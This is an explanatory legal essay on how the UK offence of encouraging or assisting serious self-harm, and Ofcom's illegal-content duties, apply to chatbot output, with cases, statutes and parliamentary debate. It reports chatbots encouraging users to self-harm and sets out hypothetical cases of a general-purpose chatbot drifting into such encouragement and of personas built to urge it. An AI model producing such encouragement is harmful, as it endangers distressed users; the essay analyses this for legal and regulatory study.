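# Chatbot outputs and the UK offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm

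## The offence and the two questions it raises about chatbots

Encouraging or assisting another person to seriously harm themselves is a crime in the United Kingdom under section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Most of the Act is about the duties of social media sites, search engines and other online services, which Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces. Services have duties about "illegal content", which the Act defines as content that amounts to one of the offences it covers. The self-harm offence is one of these, so a person can be imprisoned under section 184, and the same section can determine what a company must do about material on its service.

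Chatbots fit this offence awkwardly. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, now usually by using a generative AI model to compose new text in reply to the user. In *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), Ofcom acknowledged reports that chatbots had encouraged people to harm themselves or take their own lives. But Parliament wrote section 184 for people who do this, and the section begins with the words "A person". In May 2025, six days after the first man charged under the section pleaded guilty, the law firm Forbes Solicitors asked in *Encouraging self-harm online* (2025) whether an AI chatbot would be next.

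### What section 184 requires

To commit the offence, the defendant (D) must do a "relevant act" that is capable of encouraging or assisting another person to commit serious self-harm. D must also intend the act to encourage or assist serious self-harm. The prosecution must prove all of these elements.

D has to be a person. Software has no legal personality, which means that nobody can charge a chatbot, whatever it produces.

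The relevant acts form a closed list. D can communicate in person, send or publish an electronic communication, or show one to somebody. Print and correspondence are on the list too, and so is handing over an item that stores data, such as a memory stick. All of these are ways of passing on words, images or other information. D need not have written any of it: forwarding a stranger's message is enough, and a message that contains a link takes in the content directly behind the link. A course of conduct counts as an act, so a prosecutor can put a month of messages to the court as one piece of behaviour. (The company whose internet service carries a message does not count as its sender.)

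Whether an act is capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm depends on what it could do, so a message that the recipient deletes unread might still qualify. Encouragement includes threats and other pressure, and D can commit the offence even if no one comes to harm.

The mental element of the offence is intention, which is the main limit on its scope. Recklessness or carelessness is not enough under section 184. Somebody who posts about their own history of self-harm, knowing that a reader might take it badly, does not commit the offence unless they meant to encourage or assist serious self-harm. Both section 184 and the offence that will replace it require intention and capability. In *Crackdown on those who assist in self-harm*, a press release of May 2025 about the new offence, the government explained that these requirements are there so that the law does not fall on vulnerable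 people who talk about what they have been through.

The harm must be to "another person", but the defendant need not know or identify that person. A public forum post addressed to nobody in particular can meet this requirement.

Finally, the self-harm has to be serious. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland that means grievous bodily harm, a term from an 1861 statute that courts read as really serious injury. In Scotland the phrase is "severe injury". Successive acts count if together they reach the threshold, and self-harm can also consist of failing to do something. The threshold applies to the mental element as well, so someone who urges another person to inflict a single minor injury on themselves, and intends nothing more, has probably not committed this offence.

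The maximum sentence is five years' imprisonment after conviction on indictment, the procedure for more serious cases. Lower courts can impose up to 12 months in Scotland, six months in Northern Ireland, and the general limit for magistrates' courts in England and Wales.

### Where the offence came from

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, proposed the offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm in *Modernising Communications Offences*, its final report on communications offences, published on 21 July 2021. The report also recommended new offences for harmful messages and for cyberflashing, the sending of unsolicited sexual images. The Law Commission wanted better protection against new kinds of online abuse, but it also thought that some existing offences were broad enough to interfere with free expression. The report's summary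 opens with harms that people inflict on one another using phones and social media, such as bullying a victim at home or controlling a partner.

The Law Commission reported that the government later agreed to add its self-harm recommendation to the Online Safety Bill. The Commission had proposed an offence modelled on the much older crime of encouraging or assisting suicide, but the offence Parliament enacted in 2023, section 184, covered only communications, publications and correspondence. The government said in *Crackdown on those who assist in self-harm* that this gave the recommendation only "partial effect". Section 184 came into force on 31 January 2024.

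### An ordinary case: Tyler Webb

Tyler Webb, from Loughborough in the English Midlands, was the first person charged under section 184. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, describes the case in *Prison term for ‘legal first’ prosecution*. Webb met a 22-year-old woman in an online forum about mental health difficulties. Over the messaging app Telegram, he repeatedly urged her to injure herself, and then to end her life while he watched on a video call. She survived, recorded one of the calls and went to the police.

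Prosecutors charged Webb with the self-harm offence on 12 July 2024 and later added encouraging suicide. He pleaded guilty to both at Leicester Crown Court on 9 May 2025. On 4 July (The Star, *Man who encouraged woman to kill herself sentenced*, 2025), the court sentenced him to nine years and four months. He will begin the sentence in hospital because of his mental illness. Most of the sentence was for encouraging suicide, and one year and two months was for the self-harm offence.

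Each element of the offence is easy to identify in Webb's case. He sent communications to another person, and they were capable of encouraging her, since she had injured herself at his request the first time they spoke. Intention needed more evidence, which the CPS listed. Webb had met her on a mental health forum, so he knew that she was vulnerable, and he knew from experience that she would do what he asked. He had watched one attempt on her life and then tried to bring about another, which in the prosecutors' view ruled out any defence that he was fantasising or playing a role. The recorded call captured his persistence, and violent images showed his "mindset". All of this is evidence about what one man knew and wanted. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to weigh it. Nor did a court have to decide whether any injury she suffered was grievous, and the offence did not require that it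 was.

The CPS account includes an alternative that section 184 does not contain. It describes the prosecution's task as showing that Webb intended to encourage self-harm or suicide, "or that he believed his acts were capable" of doing so. The section requires intention, although knowing that words could push someone towards self-harm may be good evidence of it. The difference hardly mattered for Webb, but it could matter a great deal for a company that knows its chatbot sometimes produces such words.

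Other convictions have followed, also of people who pressured their victims themselves. At Woolwich Crown Court, the CPS secured the first guilty verdicts for the offence after a jury trial, against a group whose victims felt they had no choice but to comply. At Sheffield, according to the CPS's *Teenager associated with online sextortion network jailed under Online Safety Act*, Elijah Palmer received four years and nine months for encouraging a young victim to self-harm and for several sexual and other offences.

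### The 2026 replacement

Parliament has already legislated to replace section 184. Section 135 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still requires an act capable of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm, and an intention that it should do so. It still doesn't require actual harm or an identified victim, and the maximum sentence remains five years. But it replaces the closed list of communications with a definition of "act" that covers any conduct except conduct consisting only of omissions. The change is clearly aimed at people who physically supply the means of self-harm, which section 184 does not cover.

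The change may matter for chatbots even though section 184 already covers words, which are what chatbots produce. Under the old list, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant sent, published or showed something, whereas under the new definition the act could be designing or configuring a system, if the defendant had the required intention.

Section 136 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a rule about mistaken belief that section 184 lacks. If an act could not in fact have encouraged anyone, the court still treats it as capable of doing so if it would have been capable on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. For example, a man who urges self-harm on someone he believes is a distressed teenager can still be guilty if the account belongs to a police officer.

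Neither section gives guidance on how to prove intention. An amendment moved in the House of Lords on 2 March 2026 would have required the government to issue guidance on the new offence after consulting self-harm charities, mental health professionals and criminal lawyers (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The government would have had to consult the lawyers on the intent requirement, among other subjects. The two sections as enacted do not include this duty.

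The new offence does not appear to be in force yet. In late August 2026 the government's legislation website still marked both sections "prospective", meaning that no minister had fixed a start date. On 9 November Powell, in *MOJ circular*, reported a Ministry of Justice notice that sections 104, 105, 107 and 137 of the same Act had begun to apply. Section 137, on child abduction, immediately follows the self-harm provisions, which were not on the list. A separate order could have brought them into force, so their absence is only suggestive. On this evidence, section 184 was still the law across the UK in November 2026.

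Section 184 will remain law in Scotland. Under section 254 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the new offence and the repeal of section 184 extend only to England and Wales and to Northern Ireland. When the change takes effect, Scottish prosecutors will still use the 2023 offence, with its list of communications, while prosecutors in England and Wales will use the wider new offence. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice sets the start date there, so the old offence could also remain in force there for a time.

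### Guilt and duty

When a chatbot produces encouragement to self-harm, people tend to ask whether that is illegal. This runs together two questions with different answers.

One question is whether anyone has committed the self-harm offence. A criminal court decides this for a particular defendant, and the prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison.

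The other question is whether the company running the chatbot owes duties under the *Online Safety Act* and has met them. Ofcom is the authority on this question, and it looks at how a service manages risk. The duties listed in Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) include assessing the risk that users will meet harmful content, taking proportionate steps to reduce it, and giving users an easy way to report illegal posts. A company that fails can face a fine. The self-harm offence is relevant because it helps define the content these duties cover. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) records that it has been a priority offence since December 2025, a status that calls for proactive steps. When a service judges a piece of content, it applies a less demanding test than a criminal court would.

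The answer to either question can be yes when the answer to the other is no. Webb's guilt did not depend on how well Telegram policed its users. A platform that never assesses its risks can be in breach even if none of its users has committed a crime. Ofcom cannot regulate some chatbots at all because of how they work, however harmful their output is.

### Four test cases

The difficulties depend heavily on who did what, so it helps to have some fixed examples. All four are hypothetical.

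1. A man wants his former partner to hurt herself badly. He has a chatbot write the encouragement, copies the text and sends it to her. This is Webb's case with a different author for the words.

2. A user of a chatbot platform builds a persona designed to urge self-harm on whoever talks to it, and publishes it for other users. The creator never speaks to a victim and never sees the particular sentences that the persona produces. People certainly do publish personas of a disturbing kind: Ofcom wrote its 2024 letter partly because users of one platform had made "virtual clones" of real people, among them Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two children who had died.

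3. A general-purpose chatbot, which nobody built for any harmful end, drifts into encouragement during a long private conversation with a distressed user. No one else sees the exchange, and no human being chose the words or wanted them. The law firm Wiggin notes that incidents of chatbots encouraging self-harm have already led to a number of lawsuits against major AI companies in the United States.

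4. The facts are those of the third case, except that the company behind the chatbot knows. Its staff have read the complaints and seen the transcripts, they understand that it will happen again, and they leave the product as it is. There is now a human mind in the story, with knowledge in it. Whether that knowledge amounts to an intention to encourage anyone is much less clear, and so is whether leaving a product alone is an act at all.

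## Who could be guilty when no human wrote the words

The easiest of the four test cases is the man who has a chatbot write the encouragement and then sends it to his former partner. He is guilty, just as he would be if he had written it himself. Under section 184(7) of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, D need not have written the message. This rule applies whoever or whatever the author was, although its drafters probably had human authors in mind, since one of their examples is a forwarded direct message. Using a chatbot may make his intention easier to prove. Webb's prosecutors had to infer his intention from recordings and images, whereas a log of this man's prompts would show him asking for the encouragement.

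So a person can commit the offence even when no human wrote the words, but only if they did a relevant act and intended the result. Such a person is harder to find in the other three cases.

### The chatbot

The chatbot itself cannot be guilty. Jonathan Hall KC, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2022), wrote in a footnote to a note on the Online Safety Bill that the bill's references to conduct implicitly meant conduct by a person and not by a bot, "which could not commit an offence".

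Parliament could give some AI systems legal personality, a possibility raised in the Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. One reason for doing so is the risk of "liability gaps", in which, as Legal Cheek quotes the paper, "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. The paper makes no proposals for reform, and Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports its warning that the law would also need some way to punish a system that committed a crime. For the self-harm offence, a court would also have to decide whether a language model intends anything. Companies already have legal personality, but the law still has to attribute a human's intention to them before it can convict them of a crime that requires intention.

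### The user

A distressed man who deliberately coaxes a chatbot into encouraging him to hurt himself commits no offence under section 184, because the section concerns the self-harm of "another person" and his prompts put only himself at risk. This is true even though he has sent electronic communications and may well have wanted the result. A journalist who tests a chatbot by pretending to be in distress also commits no offence.

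A user who passes the output on could be guilty, depending on why they did so. Posting a transcript puts the words in front of other people, any of whom can be the "other person" in the offence. A user who posts it in a forum for people who self-harm, hoping that a reader will act on it, has the required mental element, but one who publishes it as a warning does not.

### The maker of a persona

The creator in the second test case built a persona to urge self-harm on whoever talks to it, so his intention is not in much doubt. It makes no difference that he never learns who his victims are. The act is harder to establish, because section 184 covers only a closed list of communications, and he published a character, with a name, a description and some instructions to the model, before the sentences that reached the victim existed.

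Lawyers for the persona's creator would say that he gave instructions to a machine and communicated nothing to the victim. The prosecution would answer that a person who sets up a program to send messages is sending them, much as a person who schedules an email is sending it. The prosecution's argument seems stronger. It is stronger still if the persona's public description or opening message encourages serious self-harm, because the creator has then published encouragement directly.

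Section 184(6) probably doesn't help the prosecution. It treats D as having done an act that he arranged for someone else to do, but that someone else must be "a person", which excludes the chatbot. A prosecutor might reply that the creator arranged for the platform company, which is a legal person, to send the messages. But under section 184(10), the provider of an internet service is not the sender.

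The replacement offence avoids most of these problems. Any positive conduct can be the act under section 135 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, so building and publishing the persona would count. Under section 136(2), capability depends on what D believed would happen. A creator whose persona refuses every harmful request could therefore still be guilty if he expected it to comply.

DIGIT reports that Hall himself made an "Osama bin Laden" chatbot on Character.ai, a platform for user-made chatbots, and that this was not illegal under UK law. He nonetheless thought that creating a "terrorist LLM" (large language model) to help somebody encourage terrorism would be an offence. Hall was running an experiment and presumably did not want to radicalise anyone. Under section 184, purpose would also distinguish a persona written for a horror story from one written to hurt people, even if the two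 sometimes produced similar sentences.

### The company and the meaning of intention

In the third test case, a general-purpose chatbot drifts into encouraging serious self-harm in a private conversation. Nobody at the company knows, so nobody there can have intended it, and there is no offence. The Law Commission's paper discusses a comparable problem in which a company lets an autonomous AI system write to investors and the system makes false statements. The employees did not know about the falsehoods because, in the paper's words as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, "no humans checked the outputs before they were sent". The paper then considers whether such a company could even be reckless, which is a lower standard than section 184 requires.

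The fourth case is harder, because the company knows that its chatbot sometimes does this and leaves it running. Whether that could amount to intention depends on the general criminal law, because section 184 does not define the word.

In English law a person intends a result if it is their aim or purpose, however likely they are to achieve it. The company does not intend self-harm in this sense, since it wants satisfied customers and would prefer that its chatbot never encouraged or assisted it. But a jury can sometimes find intention without such an aim. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface in a temper, without aiming to hurt him. The House of Lords held that a jury may find intention in such a case only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant appreciated that it was. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003),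 the Court of Appeal treated this as a rule about evidence, so a jury may find intention when the defendant foresaw a virtually certain result, but does not have to.

Foreseeing a result as less than virtually certain is at most recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. In any single conversation, the company is therefore at most reckless, because it knows of and accepts only a small chance that the chatbot will encourage the user to self-harm.

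The prosecution could try to rely on all of a chatbot's conversations taken together. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and encourages serious self-harm in one in a million, that is an average of ten a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without any is less than one in 20,000. The company may not know who will receive the encouragement, but it can be virtually certain that somebody will. Section 184 does not require an identified victim and allows a course of conduct to count as one act, so in theory the argument fits the offence.

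A court would have good reason not to treat statistical certainty as intention. Every large car manufacturer can be virtually certain that people will die in its cars this year, but nobody thinks it intends to kill them. If statistical certainty were enough, the line between intention and recklessness would depend mostly on how many customers a company had. *Woollin* also concerned the effect of one man's act on one child. Its test allows a jury to find intention but does not require it to. A prosecution based only on error rates would probably fail.

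The case against the company would be stronger if its staff flagged one particular persona that encourages self-harm in almost every conversation, and a manager read the transcripts and kept it available because it was popular. The certainty would then attach to a specific product and a specific decision, and the comparison with cars would be much weaker. If a company is ever convicted on the basis of foresight, it will probably be on facts like these.

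In section 184, "act" includes an omission only in the definition of self-harm. This implies that the defendant must do something positive to commit the offence, rather than merely fail to act, and the 2026 definition makes this explicit. A prosecutor would therefore avoid accusing the company of failing to fix its chatbot. The better charge is that the company kept operating the chatbot, which it does again each time the system answers a user.

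Practitioners have been more optimistic about prosecuting companies than this analysis suggests. Forbes Solicitors argues that the creators and operators of a chatbot can be prosecuted, and that they could face a case in negligence, or in extreme cases gross negligence, if they deploy it without meaningful safeguards when it is known to produce harmful output. That may be right in other areas of law. For instance, gross negligence can support a manslaughter charge, but only if somebody has died. Neither kind of negligence is enough for an offence under section 184, so the argument does not help a user who was encouraged to self-harm and survived.

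The view of terrorism law taken by Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, is a better guide. He wrote in January 2024 that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for what a chatbot generates, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. His *IRTL Annual Report 2023* has an annex on generative AI that discusses criminal liability at some length. DIGIT reports that he concluded the link between what AI developers do and the commission of a terrorism offence will in most cases be "impossible to prove". The main offence of encouraging terrorism, in the Terrorism Act 2006, can be committed recklessly. If developers are mostly not liable under terrorism law, they are even less likely to be liable under section 184, which requires intention.

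### Is the company the sender?

Even a company with the required intention might have a defence in section 184(10), under which the provider of an internet service does not count as the sender or publisher of messages that go out "by means of" the service. This clearly applies to Telegram in the Webb case, because Webb sent the messages and Telegram carried them. A company whose own model composed the message is in a different position, which the subsection does not mention.

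Read literally, the subsection protects the company. The company provides an internet service, and the chatbot's reply reaches the user by means of that service. The subsection has no exception for content the provider generates, or for a provider that knows what is going on. Courts are also supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

But read literally, section 184(10) would give immunity to a web forum owner who personally posted encouragement to self-harm on the forum, because he provides the service by means of which he published the post. Parliament can hardly have meant that. The more natural reading is that the subsection distinguishes the carrier of a message from its sender, and so assumes that they are different people. When a chatbot replies to a user, there is no separate sender. The prosecution could add that the subsection covers sending,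 transmitting and publishing a communication but not *showing* it to someone, which is a separate item on the list of relevant acts. This argument is rather weak, since a court may not want the protection to depend on which verb the prosecutor chooses.

The replacement is worded more narrowly. Under section 136(3) of the 2026 Act, a provider does not do an act within the offence "by reason only of" running the internet service used to send or publish a message. A company that trains a model, writes its instructions and tunes its personality has done much more than run a service, and the prosecution can point to any of that work as the act. The company's best answer is that a chatbot's service is composing replies. That is a respectable argument, but the subsection describes the service as one by which a communication is sent, and writing a communication is a different activity from sending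 it, even when one company does both.

On balance, neither provision should protect a company that composes the message, though this is clearer under section 136(3). A defence lawyer could still argue otherwise under section 184(10), which remains the law for now and will remain so in Scotland. If that argument failed, the company would have done the act, but the prosecution would still have to prove intention.

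### Senior managers

A company has no mind of its own, so the criminal law has to attribute a person's state of mind to it. Traditionally, that person had to count as the company's "directing mind and will", and was usually someone at or near board level. In a large company, such people are often not closely involved in the relevant decisions.

Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it easier to attribute an offence to an organisation. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The head of a company's chatbot division would very likely qualify. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing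 Act 2026* explains that the rule previously applied only to specific economic crimes. It now covers every offence, including the one in section 184.

Section 250 still depends on a guilty human being. The manager must have *committed* the offence, so the same person must have both done the act and had the intention. A prosecutor cannot combine what several employees knew to establish a guilty mind. Suppose that in the fourth test case the moderators have read the transcripts, a data scientist knows how often the problem occurs, and the executive who keeps the product running has seen neither the transcripts nor the figures. There is then no offence for section 250 to attribute to the company, even though its employees together know a great deal. If the executive has seen everything, the question is again whether foresight amounts to intention, but now it concerns one person.

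Section 250 would clearly help if a manager wanted users to harm themselves and configured the chatbot to that end. The manager would be guilty, and so would the company, even if its board knew nothing. That situation is unlikely and very different from the cases that worry people.

The section applies to companies incorporated abroad, but if all the conduct making up the offence took place outside the UK, the organisation is guilty only if it would have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. A foreign company would argue that everything its manager did happened at headquarters, while the prosecution would argue that the chatbot's replies appeared on a screen in Britain.

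### The chatbot offence that Parliament rejected

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (non-party) peer, proposed making it a crime in itself to supply a harmful chatbot. In a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she told the Lords that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, "meaning that there is ...".

*Crime and Policing Bill*, UK Parliament's list of the motions before the Lords in April 2026, includes proposed clauses on chatbots. One dealt with chatbots that promote terrorism or threaten national security. Another, more relevant here, would have made it an offence to create, supply or otherwise make available an AI chatbot that produces illegal content as the *Online Safety Act* defines it. If the user was under 18, the offence would also have covered content harmful to children and designs that coercively prolong a conversation. Failing to properly assess the chatbot's risks,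 or to manage them, would also have been an offence. The maximum sentence would have been five years, the same as for the self-harm offence, and directors and other officers who consented to the company's offence or connived in it would have been personally guilty.

As worded, none of these clauses required intention. The provision on coercive design mentioned it, but a coercive effect was enough. Lord Clement-Jones, who supported the clauses for the Liberal Democrats, called them "strict offences", according to Parallel Parliament. Defendants would have contested that description, because English courts normally presume that a serious crime has a mental element even when the statute doesn't mention one. But the amendments gave a defence to anyone who could prove that they took reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and gave users a clear way to report bad output. This suggests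 that the drafters deliberately chose to judge companies by the care they took rather than by their intentions.

As drafted, the new crime would still have depended on the missing human intention when the user was an adult, because illegal content has to amount to an offence and the self-harm offence requires intention. This problem would not have arisen when the user was a child, because content can be harmful to children under the Act whatever anybody intended.

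In the debate of 18 March, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, asked who would go to prison: the software engineer, the employee who presses the "publish" button, the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive. He also asked whether Apple would be liable for listing the app. The clause on officers resolved part of this, but the phrase "create, supply, or otherwise make available" is broad enough to cover quite junior people. The Lords approved the first of the clauses that day by 203 votes to 148, a government defeat according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), and the others went into the bill with it.

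The government preferred to extend Ofcom's powers. In the Commons, Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, objected that this approach focused on removing illegal content when companies should have to prevent the harm. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, answered that regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament, and that it would reach companies overseas. She added that Kidron's clauses would miss image generators and AI toys. On 14 April the Commons rejected the amendments without a vote, as Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records, and substituted a duty on the government to report on its progress towards new regulations.

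When the bill returned to the Lords two days later, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that the offences risked being disproportionate and legally uncertain and might catch people acting in good faith. Kidron complained that she had met with "process, not action" and that the government's plan still gave parents and children nowhere to go. She asked the Lords to insist on her amendments but lost by 115 votes to 121, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), which also reproduces her speech.

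Some legal commentary does not reflect that vote. In June, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described the amendments as awaiting the Commons. Clyde & Co wrongly states that the 2026 Act "creates a new criminal offence" of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. The Act contains the government's alternative. Section 248 empowers ministers to extend the *Online Safety Act* to AI services, and section 249 contains the reporting duty that the Commons substituted for Kidron's clauses. Supplying a chatbot that encourages self-harm is not in itself a crime.

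## When a chatbot's output counts as illegal content

A company running an online service has to judge for itself, without waiting for a jury, whether a message amounts to an offence and is therefore illegal content under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. It makes that judgement with far less information than a court would have, often about someone it will never hear from.

Section 192 of the Act, *Providers' judgements about the status of content*, sets out how a service must decide whether content is illegal. The service must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that all the elements of the offence are present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. It must use the relevant information reasonably available to it, which depends partly on its size and on whether people or software make the judgements.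 The government added this test while the Act was still a bill, and its *Fact sheet on changes to the illegal content duties* says the aim was greater certainty about the standard services should apply. The self-harm offence has no statutory defences, so the service mostly has to judge whether the content could encourage or assist serious self-harm and whether someone intended it to.

Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (updated 25 June 2026) confirms that this threshold is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the judgement has no criminal consequences for the user. A post can therefore be illegal content even if no prosecutor would charge its author. A moderator will usually have the message, enough of the earlier conversation to show its tone, and perhaps a complaint, while Webb's prosecutors had a recorded call and violent images.

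But the lower threshold affects only how strong the evidence has to be. The service still needs grounds to infer intention, and Ofcom accepts that it has no power to waive that requirement, so even overwhelming evidence of carelessness does not make content illegal under this offence.

### How Ofcom expects services to infer intention

Moderators cannot question the person who posted something, so Ofcom describes situations in which the words and their context are enough evidence of intent. It says the intention to encourage serious self-harm is clearest where there is sustained pressure or a malicious motive. If a person seems about to injure themselves seriously, it may be reasonable to assume that anyone whose comment appears to encourage this meant to do so. The guidance gives two examples of such content, which are messages that "egg on" a person who has expressed a wish to seriously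 self-harm and content that gives instructions for doing it.

Ofcom is readier to infer intention when content gives practical assistance. If someone posts specific instructions in a forum or chat where people are discussing an intention to seriously self-harm, the service can infer intention from the posting alone. Exceptions apply to people who are trying to reduce harm or who describe what they did themselves without recommending it.

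Other material will rarely be illegal content. Glorifying self-harm does not by itself count as encouragement. Ofcom thinks that flippant insults, tasteless jokes, fiction, news reports and accounts of a person's own experience seldom show the intention the offence requires.

In its guidance, Ofcom is especially cautious about recovery and peer support. Many people who post about self-harm are in distress themselves, and some are children. Removing their posts unnecessarily can make them feel more isolated and add to the stigma around talking about mental health. Ofcom therefore asks services to distinguish encouragement from supportive or self-expressive conversation, and to consider offering support when they remove something. It also warns that groups set up to discuss self-harm, though often helpful, are particularly likely to attract illegal content of this kind. *Illegal Harms updates*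 (Ofcom, 2026) records that Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, raised the danger of over-removal in the consultation on the new priority offences.

All of this assumes a human author. Someone who urges a person in crisis to self-harm usually wants them to do it, so the words are good evidence of intent. A chatbot can produce the same words in the same context without anyone intending harm. Ofcom says in its introduction that it will identify the offences in which bots play a notable role, but the chapter on suicide and self-harm does not mention bots. In the statement it published on the same day, Ofcom added research on chatbots to its evidence about suicide and self-harm, but declined for now to list generative AI as a risk factor because that would need a wider review covering other offences.

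### Whose state of mind counts

Under section 59(12) of the Act, references to conduct do not prevent bot-generated content from amounting to an offence, so words no human wrote can still be illegal content. Under section 192(7), the service considers the actions and state of mind of the person "who may be assumed to control" the bot (the assumed controller), or of the actual controller if it knows who that is.

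The rule works well for the bots that most people had in mind when Parliament passed the Act. Suppose two hundred accounts on a social network reply automatically to anyone who mentions self-harm, and every reply encourages it. Without knowing who runs the accounts, the network can assume that somebody does, and infer from the pattern that this person wants the recipients to hurt themselves.

A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because it is not obvious who controls it. One company may train the model and another may run it in an app with its own instructions, while the user steers each conversation by what they type. Section 192 does not define control. It refers to "a person" who may be assumed to have it, which perhaps allows for more than one person. Ofcom's description of a bot is not much help either, because it covers software that a person has programmed to do "a specific or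 predefined task", such as posting weather forecasts or answering a brand's customers out of hours. Somebody chose each of those tasks, so we can infer the controller's purpose from the task. A general-purpose model has no such task, although the statutory words "bot or other automated tool" are wide enough to include it.

The best candidate for the chatbot's controller is the company that runs it, since the company writes the standing instructions and can change them or switch the product off. Treating the user as the controller would make little sense in a private conversation, because the offence does not cover people who put only themselves at risk.

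### The persona and the private conversation

In the second test case, a user publishes a persona designed to urge anyone who talks to it to self-harm. Ofcom treats the output of user-made chatbots as user-generated content, so the platform has to apply the test for illegal content.

The platform would start with the persona's replies, which must be capable of encouraging serious self-harm. According to Ofcom, this can include psychiatric injury, or starvation to the point of really serious harm. If the replies meet that test, the platform needs to identify a controller. The creator is the natural choice because he wrote the instructions and published the result. The platform knows which account he used even if it does not know who he is.

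The offence requires a relevant act. A criminal court might have trouble deciding whether the person who published the persona "sent" sentences that did not exist when he published it. The platform can decide more easily because it needs only reasonable grounds to infer that he did a relevant act, and Ofcom treats posting content as the relevant act online.

The remaining element is intention, and the platform has unusually good evidence of it in the persona's name, description and instructions. Ofcom considers it appropriate to infer intention when a webpage or online community appears to exist to encourage self-harm, and there is no good reason to treat a persona differently. The output is therefore illegal content. Removing the persona itself is sensible, because otherwise it will keep producing similar sentences.

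The result could change if the creator had written a gloomy fictional companion and the model's output went beyond his instructions. Those instructions would then be evidence of an interest in fiction. The platform would need more, such as proof that he had seen how the persona was affecting people and promoted it for that reason.

The third test case is a general-purpose chatbot that drifts into encouraging a distressed user to self-harm in a private conversation. This analysis assumes that the company has duties about this output, which is often doubtful. The words are capable of encouraging serious self-harm, and if a human stranger had sent them, Ofcom's guidance would probably support an inference of intention. But the relevant state of mind is that of the company or the people who act for it, and they have told the model to discourage self-harm and direct users to a helpline. Nothing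 suggests that anyone there wanted it to encourage self-harm, so the output is not illegal content, even if it matches the persona's replies sentence for sentence.

This judgement is unusual because the provider is assessing its own state of mind, so it does not have to infer its intentions from the transcript.

Reading section 192(7) as a legal fiction could avoid this result, but that reading is hardest to apply when a company runs its own chatbot, which is where the problem is most serious. The service would imagine a controller behind the chatbot and give that person whatever intention the words express. The text would then be enough, and the third case would come out the same way as the second. But the subsection refers to the actual controller "depending what a provider knows", and a company knows that it runs its own chatbot. Ofcom likewise reserves the assumption for cases in which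 the service does not know the controller's identity.

Instructions telling the model to encourage self-harm would be enough to support an inference that the company intended it, and internal messages showing that someone wanted the model to do so might be enough. The fourth test case, in which staff know about the problem and leave the product unchanged, is less clear. If staff know that a particular feature encourages nearly everyone who uses it to self-harm, that could give reasonable grounds to infer intention, even if it would not persuade a jury. Knowledge of a low error rate across millions of conversations would not give reasonable grounds, for the same reasons that a prosecution on that basis would be unlikely to succeed.

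### Scripted bots and generative ones

Practitioners have noticed the gap but have not always described it accurately. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* argues that section 59(12) concerns the action part of a crime and does not let a bot satisfy the mental element. It adds that the Act does not expressly address whether a service can attribute a chatbot's actions to its provider or user. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) makes the same argument in the same words.

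The firm is right about section 59(12), but its account leaves out section 192(7), which expressly refers to the mental state of whoever controls the bot. An earlier note, Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom's draft guidance on identifying illegal content*, had summarised that rule. The Act therefore specifies whose intention matters, at least in outline, but it provides no way to find an intention when the controller has none.

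Taylor Wessing also suggests that attributing intent might be more convincing when a chatbot follows rules than when it uses AI and is less predictable. This is plausible because a reply that a person wrote in advance is evidence of what that person wanted, whereas a generative model may produce a reply that nobody involved expected.

Still, the type of technology is only a rough guide to intention. The persona in the second test case runs on a generative model, and its creator's intention is plain from his instructions. A scripted bot can also produce harmful output that its author never intended. If someone thinking of marathons and new jobs wrote a bot to congratulate users on any plan they announced, it would also congratulate a user who announced a plan to self-harm. A more useful guide would be how closely the harmful output follows what a human asked for.

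### Single messages and kinds of content

The discussion so far has considered one persona or conversation at a time. The Online Safety Act Network's *Illegal content judgements guidance*, a submission on Ofcom's November 2023 draft, objects that this approach puts too much weight on taking content down. The network's analysis, *Ofcom's illegal content judgements guidance*, points out that the Act's duties concern the design and operation of a service, and that a company has to make design choices before any particular item exists. Section 192 refers to "illegal content of a particular kind". The network concludes that a service cannot infer intention from the same signals when designing a system as when judging a single post. It also argues for the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities.

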